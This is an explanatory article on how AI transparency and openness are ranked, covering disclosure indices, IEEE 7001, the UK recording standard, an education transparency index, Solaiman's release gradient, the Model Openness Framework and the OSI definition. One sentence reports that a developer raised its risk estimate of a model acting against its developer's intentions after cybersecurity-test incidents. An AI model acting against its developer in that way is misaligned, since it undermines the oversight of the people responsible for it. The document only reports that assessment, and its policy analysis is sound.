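# Transparency tiers for AI systems and how they are assigned to large language models

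## What is disclosed about a language model, and how disclosures become a rank

A transparency tier ranks an AI system by how much its developer discloses about the system's data, training, behaviour and use. Researchers and nonprofit organisations have drawn up several ranking schemes, some with levels or classes and some with scores out of a hundred. Most of the recent ones deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. What a developer could disclose about a model depends on how it makes and sells the model.

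### How developers make and sell a model

Few developers have published their whole training process. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, did so for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a base model in three steps. The model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text, then on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on another 50 or 100 billion that included many long documents. These steps are all pre-training in the broad sense. A base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant until post-training. The Olmo team gave the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and finally problems to attempt, with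 a reward for good attempts (reinforcement learning).

Developers can disclose the data for these stages in very different amounts of detail. The Olmo team released the tokens that the model trained on and the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which they drew the pre-training mix. A written description reveals less. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on its model of that name, divides the pre-training text into 19 categories. Filtered and synthetic web pages make up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, and the rest includes code, mathematics, legal texts and material in 11 named languages. Such a list shows the make-up of the data, but not whether a particular book is in it.

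*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, called indicators. The more detailed indicators cover whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, what it paid for them, and the instructions and working conditions of the people who wrote training examples. Only IBM named its licensed sources. For outsiders who want to know how a developer steered a model's tone and refusals, the most important post-training data is the data that compares good and bad answers.

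Compute, the processing power used in training, seems easier to report because it takes only a few numbers, but cost figures are hard to compare unless developers state what they cover. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the larger Olmo 3 model took 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips about 56 days, with some 47 spent on the base model and 9 on post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research that led to the recipe. IBM, by contrast, told Wan and colleagues that its small Granite 3 model cost $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final pre-training run. Developers can also report the energy, water and carbon emissions behind a training run, but ten of the 13 companies reported none of these.

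The "code" of a language model is several programs, for cleaning the data, training, fine-tuning and running the finished model, and a developer can release one without the others. Developers may also publish only the final weights, or add the base model and the checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way. Checkpoints make some research possible that final weights do not. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training alters the way models use what they represent internally, compares six open-weight base models with their finished versions. It can follow the change stage by stage for only three of them, because the developers of the other three had not released a checkpoint after each stage.

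Before launch the developer tests the model and usually publishes the results in a model card or, for a whole product, a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. For the last of these, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. To check a score, outsiders need the test prompts and code, and they need to know whether the test questions were in the training data. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on capabilities, two published enough for others to repeat the tests, and none disclosed the overlap with training data. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which meaningless rewards improved a model's scores as much as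 correct ones did, an effect they attribute to test questions in earlier training data.

Customers reach the finished model through an app or through a programming interface (API) that their own software calls. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that a customer sends to Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that the model writes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is on general sale, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A customer therefore buys a set of weights plus several layers around it, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own words) and filters that block certain exchanges. A developer can disclose those layers too, as well as how many people use the model after launch,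 what they use it for, and which misuse or security incidents have occurred. Developers disclose little about what happens after launch, and not always by choice. Some companies that sell to businesses told Wan and colleagues that they lack this information because their customers hold it.

### Transparency, openness and explainability

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system. Openness is the release of the system's parts, such as weights, code or data, under terms that let others use them. Explainability is the ability to give the reasons a model produced a particular answer and not another.

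Openness may not bring transparency, though many writers treat it as though it does. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) analyses 98 concepts of openness from across the sciences and humanities, and classes transparency as one of the effects that people want from openness. The paper also notes that weights and code, without documentation and training data, are not enough for outsiders to study and modify an AI system as they can with open-source software.

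One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Kimi's launch post presents it as the first open model of its size, with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. Moonshot also published code for its training infrastructure, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that it did not release the training datasets and described only how it had collected them. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from 腾讯科技, the Chinese company Tencent's technology news service, Moonshot also did not disclose the number or type of chips used in the main pre-training run, or the total number of training tokens. The explainer does draw at length on Moonshot's technical report for the model's design. A laboratory can therefore run K3, alter it and inspect every weight without knowing what text it was trained on.

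Palmyra X5 is the reverse case. Its developer, Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, withholds the weights and offers the model through an API, but Wan and colleagues ranked Writer among the three most transparent of the 13 companies in their index. Writer disclosed everything they asked about compute, including energy and water use, as well as the size of its training data and a total cost of around $7 million to $8 million. The developers of three much better-known open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and Llama 4, averaged 30 points out of 100 in the index, while the top group averaged 78.

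Explainability is harder to separate from transparency, and some researchers treat it as a part of transparency. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) count both interpretability and explainability under transparency. They define interpretability as the extent to which humans can directly understand a model's internals, and explainability as the active processes that produce reasons humans can understand. Disclosure supports this work because researchers need the weights to examine a model's internals and the training data to trace an answer back to its sources, which the Olmo 3 release allows. But a developer can publish every weight and every training document and still be unable to say why the model gave a wrong answer, and most outputs of large models remain unexplained.

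### Four ways of turning disclosures into a rank

An assessor with a complete list of what a developer has disclosed and released still needs a rule for turning that list into a rank. Participants at the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 40 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in February 2024, sorted the existing approaches into three groups: binary labels, scores on a set of criteria, and gradients (Marda, 2024, *Technical Readout*). Another approach is the cumulative scheme, which also uses criteria but works quite differently from a sum of points.

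A *binary label* has one threshold, which a system either meets or does not. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI that requires code, weights and information about the data. A binary label suits anyone who needs a yes or no, such as a purchasing department, but it does not distinguish among the systems that fail. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for, so all sixteen get the same result as a model with no public documentation.

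In a *cumulative scheme*, a system reaches a tier only when it meets every requirement of that tier and of all the tiers below. The Model Openness Framework, which sorts releases into classes by the components they include, follows this principle. A good argument for it, made in Marda's readout, is that some benefits of openness appear only when several parts are open together. For instance, a researcher may need the code, the data and the weights to reproduce a model. The drawback is that a system missing one requirement of a low tier cannot reach that tier or any above it, even if it meets all their other requirements.

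An *additive scheme* gives points for each item disclosed and sums them, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. Even a secretive developer can therefore raise its score with a small disclosure. But a full account of usage policies can make up for disclosing nothing about data, and two developers with the same total may have disclosed almost entirely different things.

A *gradient* places systems along a scale from closed to open, with intermediate positions such as access through an API or downloads for approved researchers. Marda's example is a paper on release methods by the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman. Some participants at the convening drew a separate gradient for each component. This describes a system well but gives it several positions, so assigning a single rank requires a further rule for combining them.

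In a hypothetical case, the developer of Model A releases the model's weights and training code but publishes nothing else. The developer of Model B withholds both but describes the training data, compute and test results.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | no |
| Training code | yes | no |
| Description of data | no | yes |
| Compute | no | yes |
| Test results | no | yes |

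In a cumulative scheme with five tiers, ordered as in the table, Model A meets the first two requirements but not the third, so it is placed in tier 2. Model B fails the first requirement, so it gets no tier, regardless of what its developer has published about the rest. In an additive scheme with one point per item, Model A has two points and Model B has three, so Model B ranks higher.

Both results depend on choices that look minor. If the ladder starts with data, compute and tests, B reaches tier 3 and A gets nothing. In the additive scheme, if releasing weights earns *w* points and every other item earns one, A scores *w* + 1 and B scores three, so A leads when *w* is greater than two. Splitting a question can also shift the result, even if every item earns one point. If "description of data" becomes three questions, on sources, size and languages, and the developer of Model B answers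 all three, B leads by five to two.

The rankings of Models A and B conflict because their developers disclose different things, and counting disclosures cannot settle whether weights matter more than an account of the data. A Model C with all five items could not rank below A or B under either kind of scheme, whatever the order of the tiers or the points given to each item. The scoring rule is a judgement about what matters, even when its authors give every item one point and consider that neutral. Of the hundred indicators that Wan and colleagues use, 20 concern training data, nine concern compute, and one covers whether the weights are open. Those proportions suit an index of what companies tell the public, but a hospital that has to run a model on its own machines, because patient records may not leave the building, would first check whether the weights are open.

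## Tiers defined by who has to understand the system, 2018 to 2022

Several early schemes graded an AI system by what particular groups of people could learn about it, because a parent whose child uses a homework app needs different information from a researcher who studies neural networks. These schemes were mostly meant for robots, government software and small prediction systems, since OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until the end of 2022. They could also draw on three kinds of document that researchers had recently proposed for describing data, models and AI services.

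### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, which describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection process and recommended uses. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues added the *model card*. A model card covers the model's intended uses, other foreseeable uses, training and test data, and ethical caveats, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024) from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The card also reports the model's performance, with separate results for different groups of people and settings. IBM researchers proposed the *FactSheet*, also in 2019. *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* (Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin, 2022) describes it as a document in which the provider of an AI service sets out the service's functions, performance, safety and security.

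These documents have suggested headings, but developers decide how much to write under each. NTIA shows how much the results can differ, even though Google, Meta and OpenAI all cited the paper by Mitchell and colleagues as their template. In the card for its first LLaMA model, from March 2023, Meta listed each source's share of the training data, such as 67% from CCNet (a collection of web pages) and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. Four months later, in the card for Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data, with none from its own products. Google described the intended uses and known limits of PaLM 2 but gave little detail about its training data, and published no such document for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or training method, or how it had built the dataset. The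 BigScience project, by contrast, published a short model card for BLOOMZ, a detailed card for its dataset and a paper on its fine-tuning.

A reader comparing these documents cannot tell why something is missing. The developer may be hiding it, may never have measured it, or may have decided it did not apply to the model. NTIA likens the work this leaves for consumers to reading dense privacy policies. It recommends standard formats, with several versions that vary in detail to suit readers with different levels of knowledge.

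### A ranking by algorithm

In *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection of papers from a workshop in Melbourne, Baqais, Baig and Grobler made an early attempt at a ranking. They sorted AI systems into eight levels by the complexity of their algorithms rather than by disclosures, with Level 1 the most transparent.

| Level | Random steps | Architecture | Concept | Iterations | Example |
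|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | simple | simple | few | naive Bayes |
| 2 | no | simple | simple | many | decision trees |
| 3 | no | simple | hard | few | linear discriminant analysis |
| 4 | no | simple | hard | many | fuzzy logic |
| 5 | yes | simple | simple | few or many | hill climbing |
| 6 | yes | simple | hard | few or many | shallow neural networks |
| 7 | yes | complex | simple | few or many | random forests |
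| 8 | yes | complex | hard | few or many | deep learning |

Randomness counts most in this ranking, followed by architecture and the difficulty of the underlying concept. The number of iterations only separates systems without random steps. Large language models are deep neural networks, so they all belong in Level 8. A developer cannot move a model up by publishing more about it, so Olmo 3, whose developer published the training data and weights, gets the same level as GPT-4, whose developer withheld even its size.

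The taxonomy captures a real difficulty, because people can follow a small decision tree by hand but cannot follow a deep network even with all its weights. But this is closer to interpretability than to transparency. In one case that Baqais and colleagues discuss, the problem was a lack of disclosure. US courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones (43% against 23%). Neither the defendants nor the courts could see how it calculated its ratings. Publishing the calculation would have helped defendants and courts, but it would not have changed the program's level in the taxonomy.

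In another paper from the workshop, Vered and colleagues ranked the information that a planning system can give its operator: only its decision (Level 0), its inputs (Level 1), what it infers from them (Level 2), and its predictions with their uncertainty (Level 3). They then had 36 students plan surveillance missions for unmanned vehicles with advice from such a system. Students worked faster and trusted the system more when they could choose which information to open than when they had to go through it in a fixed order. They also chose the right plan slightly more often, 55% of the time against 51%, but that difference could be due to chance.

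### IEEE 7001: a separate scale for each group

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) based its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on who needs to understand the system. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers all systems that can make decisions themselves, including chatbots. The draft defines transparency as giving a stakeholder honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. A system can therefore be transparent to an engineer but opaque to its user.

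The draft names five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and for each level an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the required property. The working group set level 1 at what well-designed systems already offered and made some higher levels depend on continuing research. Winfield and colleagues give simplified versions of two scales, for robots only:

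| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | an interactive visualisation or simulation | a dated log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | an answer to "why did you just do that?" | a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
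| 4 | an answer to "what would you do if …?" | a log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | not defined | tools for visualising the log |

The scale for investigators is cumulative. The one for users is not, so a manufacturer can offer a simulation without a manual.

As an example, Winfield and colleagues assess RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a cloud-based chatbot. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an online visual guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot, and level 2 for each of the other groups, assuming that its maker has added a data recorder. The assessment lists each group's level separately. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a system "compliant" without giving its levels would be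 misleading. The level a system should reach depends on the harm it could do.

A language model chatbot would get mixed results. It can tell users at the start that it is an AI, and its operator can log every message. It can also answer when a user asks why it gave a certain reply, but it generates that answer the same way as any other text. The draft requires honest information about causes, so an answer alone would not prove that the chatbot meets level 3 for users. The higher levels for certifiers can involve source code and, for systems that learn, details of the training data and its origins. The developer could show a certifier these in confidence, so a closed model might score well for certifiers while the public learns nothing about its data.

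Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a system such as a neural network is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges from them. They also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

The published version has five levels for each of the five groups, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) was still the current version of the standard in August 2026.

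### The UK standard: two tiers in every record

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard also has two tiers for different readers. The government published it in November 2021, a year after a scandal over an algorithm that estimated school exam grades and favoured pupils at private schools. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (Data in Government, 2021) attributes the tiers to a public engagement study that recommended basic information for non-experts and more detail for experts in civil society, universities and the media.

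The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), which the government last updated in May 2025, has one sheet for Tier 1 and eight for Tier 2. Tier 1 holds the tool's name, a description, a web address and a contact email. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), recommends answers of no more than a couple of sentences. Tier 2 covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the organisation's work, the model, the data and the risks. Public bodies have to fill in both tiers, so the tiers divide the information in a record and do not rank the tools.

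The standard is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public, and recommended for the rest of the public sector, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The guidance applies it to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and to tools that the public uses directly, such as a council's chatbot. Just over 70 records had been published by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The number had grown to 125 in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

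When a public body did not build the model behind its chatbot, its Tier 2 record may contain little information about that model. In July 2026 the Department for Business and Trade published *DBT: AI Chatbot* (2026), a record for a chatbot that answers companies' questions about exporting. The department identified the model as GPT-5, gave only a link to OpenAI's launch announcement under "model architecture", and left all nine fields on development data blank. It did describe its own work in some detail, including a trial with about 5,000 users and checks on whether answers matched their sources.

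The record for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the government's app, is fuller but also gives little information about the underlying model. The architecture field in the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025) is a link to Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4. The section on development data describes the roughly 100,000 government web pages that the chatbot searches for its answers, but not the text on which Anthropic trained Claude. The guidance encourages public bodies to ask suppliers for missing information, and suggests reassuring reluctant ones that the questions only call for high-level answers.

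### The Transparency Index for education

Chaudhry and colleagues at University College London went further and defined successive tiers by audience in their Transparency Index for educational software. The index started from datasheets for documenting data, model cards for models and FactSheets for finished products. The team tried out this combination while building an AI tool for a training organisation, and added questions where the existing documents did not suit education.

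The questions on *data transparency* cover how a developer collected, processed and analysed its data, including where the data came from, whether people consented, who labelled it and which sensitive attributes it contains. The developer also has to look for six kinds of bias. Historical bias, for example, comes from society and appears in the data even if nobody makes a mistake in collecting it. Deployment bias arises when people use a tool for a problem it was not meant to solve.

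*Algorithmic transparency* covers the choice, training and checking of the model. Developers explain why they chose it and list the alternatives they tried and its hyperparameters (settings such as how quickly the model adjusts its weights during training). They also state how they split the data between training and testing, and whether they tested the model on sensitive groups. *Implementation transparency* covers trials with users, monitoring and later improvements. It requires developers to set one limit below which a person must step in and another below which the system should stop working.

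The answers to these questions do not add up to a score, and Chaudhry and colleagues left a scoring system to future work. Their three tiers instead state what each audience needs before a system counts as transparent to it:

| Tier | Audience | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI researchers and practitioners | the type of model, optimisation methods, hyperparameter values, software libraries, detailed documentation of data processing, trained parameter values |
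| 2 | education-technology experts and enthusiasts | the main factors behind a prediction, accuracy, the distribution of sensitive attributes, third-party tools, datasheets and model cards, a human in the loop who understands the explanations |
| 3 | educators and parents | tests with sample users, explanations in plain sentences, a trained human who makes the final decision, weaknesses of the data and third-party tools, the carbon footprint of training |

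A human in the loop is a person who has the final say over what the system proposes. The tiers are cumulative, and the people with the least technical knowledge come last, so their tier has the most requirements. Chaudhry and colleagues explain that companies have to invest far more time and money to make a system understandable to teachers than to engineers.

That explains why parents need more than engineers do, but not why their tier should include hyperparameters, which few parents could use. Chaudhry and colleagues make a related argument that publishing code helps parents and teachers indirectly, because developers take more care when they know that outsiders can see their work. They accept that complete transparency can reveal trade secrets and overwhelm teachers with information, but answer that a company can document everything internally and share only what each audience needs.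 This is sensible advice for companies, but it fits poorly with the tiers, because Tier 1 depends on what AI practitioners know about a system, and they learn nothing from documents that the company keeps to itself.

To evaluate the index, the team approached 40 people and interviewed the 18 who agreed: nine educators, five education-technology experts and four AI practitioners, all in the UK. The team revised the index after the first ten interviews. All three groups found it useful. Transparency as an ethical question in AI products was fairly new to 17 of the 18. The practitioners said they put little effort into it because schools did not ask for it, and most of the educators and technology experts were unaware that it mattered. Practitioners suggested most of the changes, such as a short explanation of each type of bias and a clause on publishing code. One educator found the requirements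 for the public "too esoteric", and the team prepared a separate version for schools with definitions of technical terms.

The interviews are good evidence that the index interested people who build or buy educational software. They are weaker evidence for the tiers, because only the practitioners saw all the details. The educators saw mainly the purpose of the index and examples of what it would tell them. Nobody tested whether parents understood a Tier 3 system better than a Tier 1 system. Rai, Pawar and Rajendran (2023), in *Ethical Challenges and Best Practices for Transparency in AIED*, used the index to guide a literature review on AI in education and considered it robust but "mainly technical".

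### Applying the three tiers to a chatbot

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework tutor, a chatbot that runs on a closed model through an API. The tutor could reach Tier 1 only if AI practitioners knew the model's trained parameter values (its weights). The developer of a closed model does not release these, so the tutor fails on that requirement alone. It would probably also lack hyperparameter values and detailed documentation of data processing, which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4.

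A system that fails Tier 1 can't qualify for Tier 2 or 3. The company that sells the tutor could meet Tier 3 requirements by testing it with pupils, explaining its limits in plain English, training the teachers and publishing the carbon footprint. Parents might find all of this very helpful, but the tutor would still have no tier.

An open-weight model would not necessarily solve the problem. Kimi K3's weights are public, for instance, but Moonshot's description of how it collected the training data may not count as detailed documentation of data processing. A tutor that ran on Olmo 3 could plausibly reach Tier 1. It would then run into a different difficulty at Tier 2, because Chaudhry and colleagues wrote several requirements for systems that make one prediction at a time about one person. They fit a program that predicts which pupils will fail an exam much better than they fit a tutor:

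| Requirement | Program that predicts exam failure | Homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| main factors behind a prediction | attendance and earlier marks, for example | no fixed list of factors |
| accuracy | share of pupils it classifies correctly | many questions have no single right answer |
| distribution of gender, race and religion in the data | can be counted in pupils' records | web text rarely has such labels |
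| human who makes the final decision | a teacher decides whether to help the pupil | the pupil reads the reply directly |

The requirement for factors shows the difference most clearly. The practitioners in the interviews used tools such as LIME, which alters a model's input and measures how the output changes. For a program that sorts texts into categories, LIME can highlight the words that most affected the result. But a chatbot's 300-token reply is a series of 300 predictions, each depending on the whole conversation up to that point. Even if a tool could find the most important words for every token, a teacher would have 300 explanations to read and still might not know why the chatbot recommended one way of solving an equation over another.

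The tutor also lacks the kind of human in the loop that Tiers 2 and 3 require. A teacher could check some conversations afterwards, but could hardly approve every message before a pupil saw it. Public bodies have the same problem with their chatbots. In its record for GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service answers the question on human review by explaining that users can check the linked pages themselves, and the question on appeals by stating that the tool makes no decisions. If pupils counted as the humans in the loop, they would have to understand the weaknesses of the training data and be able to explain how the system works. Chaudhry and colleagues recognise systems with no human involvement elsewhere in their index, but such a system cannot get beyond Tier 1, however much its developer discloses.

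The same language model could do better in another product. If it suggested marks for essays and a teacher approved each one, there would be a single output to explain, a way to measure accuracy against teachers' own marks, and a person responsible for the decision. Such a product might meet most of Tier 2 if it used Olmo 3, but with a closed model it would still fail Tier 1 because the weights would be unavailable, however carefully the teacher checked the marks.

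## Degrees of release and classes of openness, from 2023

From 2023, researchers and standards bodies began to rank AI models by how developers released them, regardless of who the information was for. They designed their schemes for language models and image generators, so these fit chatbots better than the Transparency Index for education does. The first scheme graded how closely outsiders could work with a system. Later ones were based on which parts the developer had released and under what licence. They differ most on training data, which developers withhold most often.

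### Solaiman's gradient of release

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six levels of access, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, assigned each system to a level based on how its developer first released it.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | see what the developer chooses to show, if they know the system exists | Google's Imagen |
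| Gradual or staged | use early or smaller versions while the developer studies the risks | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | type inputs and read outputs on the developer's own service | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | send queries from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | run and alter the model on their own machines, often without the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
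| Fully open | examine and reuse every part, including the training data | BLOOM |

At the second level, a developer releases a system in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. Anyone can now download the largest version. Stability AI tried something similar with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

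The main trade-off Solaiman describes is between concentrated power and the risk of misuse. Only the developer can study a fully closed system, and most developers of large systems are wealthy companies in a few Western countries. These companies may miss failures that affect people unlike their staff. More open systems allow independent audits and research, but their developers find it harder to track misuse, and anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its content filters. An API is a compromise, because the developer can log queries, limit their number and cut off a customer, while researchers can still run large tests. Those tests sometimes reveal details the developer has not disclosed, such as the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API, which researchers worked out using testing software from EleutherAI, an open research collective.

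Developers also decide whether to open a hosted, API or downloadable system to everyone or only to approved users. Limiting access to approved users works poorly for downloads, since an approved researcher can pass the weights on. Even a public download does not give everyone equal access, because large models need hardware that few people own.

Solaiman found that restricted releases became more common after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be near the open end of the range, while large companies kept their most powerful models closed. Size is now a much poorer predictor of openness, because anyone can download a model as large as Kimi K3.

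The gradient ranks access, so two models at the same level can differ widely in what their developers have documented. Palmyra X5 and GPT-4 are both at the API level, though Writer disclosed far more about its model than OpenAI did. The downloadable level includes both developers who release only the weights and those who release everything except the training data. Even for the most open level, Solaiman requires only basic documentation of each part and notes that releases may differ in detail. Her levels are useful to a developer choosing how to release a system, or to a government asking who could misuse it, but they cannot be used to find out what a model was trained on.

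### The Model Openness Framework

White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) developed *The Model Openness Framework* in the Generative AI Commons, a Linux Foundation project, and first published it in March 2024. It focuses on a model's components rather than on access to the model. The October 2024 revision lists 17 components in three classes, with Class III the lowest, and sets a licence condition for each component.

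| Class | Component | Licence condition |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | model architecture, as code | open-source licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) |
| | final weights | OSI-approved licence or permissive open-data licence |
| | technical report or research paper | permissive open-content licence |
| | evaluation results | permissive open-content licence |
| | model card | permissive open-content licence |
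| | data card | permissive open-content licence |
| | sample outputs (optional) | no licence or restrictions |
| II: Open Tooling | training, validation and testing code | OSI-approved licence |
| | inference code, which runs the finished model | OSI-approved licence |
| | evaluation code | OSI-approved licence |
| | evaluation data | permissive open-data or open-content licence |
| | supporting libraries and tools | OSI-approved licence |
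| I: Open Science | research paper | permissive open-content licence |
| | datasets | any licence, or none |
| | data preprocessing code | OSI-approved licence |
| | intermediate checkpoints | open licence, preferably for data |
| | model metadata (optional) | permissive open-data licence |

The training code component includes the programs for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the datasets component includes the text and human judgements from post-training. A developer that tested its model on well-known public benchmarks can name them instead of releasing the evaluation data. It can also link to raw datasets that are already online if it publishes the code that processed them. A data card gives summary statistics and describes how the developer collected the data. White and colleagues recommend what it should contain but set no minimum level of detail.

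The list has hardly changed since. Arnaud Le Hors, an IBM engineer who co-chairs the Generative AI Commons, presented the same classes in May 2026, with supporting libraries and tools marked as optional. The number of components is sometimes given as 16 in the framework's documents, apparently because the final weights and intermediate checkpoints are counted as one.

Le Hors's slides, *MOT* (2026), define an open licence as one that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute a component for any purpose. This excludes many popular "open" models. The Llama 2 and OpenRAIL licences restrict what people may do with a model, so a release under either gets no class. White and colleagues accept software licences such as Apache 2.0 on weights, but would like developers to stop using them that way. They regard weights as data, which most software licences do not mention, and worry that a developer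 could demand royalties once many people depend on its model. In a later abstract for the NeurIPS conference, White and colleagues announced OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models.

The framework's loosest condition applies to datasets in Class I, the highest class. This is practical because developers rarely own the web pages they train on and cannot license them to others. But according to Le Hors's slides, every component needs an open licence, and in the documentation for the framework's online tool, a component without a licence counts as not open. Under that stricter rule, a developer could publish all its training data and still not qualify for Class I because it cannot license the data.

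White and colleagues describe openness as binary, since a component either has an open licence or does not. The cumulative classes measure how complete a model's set of open components is. They prefer classes to a calculated index because developers can see from them which essential parts to release together. According to Le Hors, Class III lets people build products on a model and fine-tune it, Class II also lets them check benchmark claims and understand the training process, and Class I also lets them audit the whole development process and produce a similar model.

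#### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer releases a language model's architecture code and final weights under Apache 2.0, and a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card under CC-BY, a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. An assessor lists everything in the release, matches each item to a component, then checks the licences. The release includes all six components required for Class III under acceptable licences, so the model qualifies. The assessor then checks the Class II requirements and stops on finding no training code, so the model stays in Class III.

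If the developer publishes the full training datasets and the preprocessing code, outsiders can learn far more about the model, but it stays in Class III because the training code is still missing. If the developer changes the licence on the weights to exclude large competitors, the model no longer qualifies for any class. Model A from the first section, whose developer released weights and training code but no documents, would not qualify for one either.

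A closed model fails at the first step because its weights are unavailable, even if its developer publishes a long system card. No class exists below Class III, so the framework gives Palmyra X5 the same result as a model whose developer publishes nothing.

#### Who submits and who checks

Developers classify their own models, and White and colleagues state that no central authority does so. A user enters a model's components and their licences on a public website, the Model Openness Tool, which determines the model's class and offers a badge for the model's web page. If a component has an open licence meant for another type of material, such as a software licence on a document, the tool accepts it with a warning.

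Anyone, not just a model's developer, can propose a new model or a change to an existing entry in LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool* through GitHub, according to its documentation. The result depends on what that person enters, so a data card of three vague paragraphs counts as much as one of 30 pages. White and colleagues rely on the public to spot false entries and file disputes, and expect a developer that misrepresents its model to suffer only in reputation. That may work for famous models, which many people examine, but it offers much less assurance about a small model that a hospital or town council is considering, since few outsiders may have looked at the files.

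### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative spent two years consulting on version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which has a single threshold. An AI system qualifies if people can use it for any purpose without permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer has to provide the code for training and running the system. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the data requirement as enough information for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system.

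The developer does not always have to hand over the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four kinds by what the law allows:

| Kind of training data | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Open: others may copy, modify and reshare it | the data |
| Public: others can inspect it while it remains available | full details of where to find it |
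| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable: personal medical records, for example | a detailed description of the data and how the developer collected it |

When data can't be shared, its description should be good enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

During drafting, volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. The OSI does not treat these results as certifications and has no plans to review individual systems. Developers therefore judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, as they do under the Model Openness Framework.

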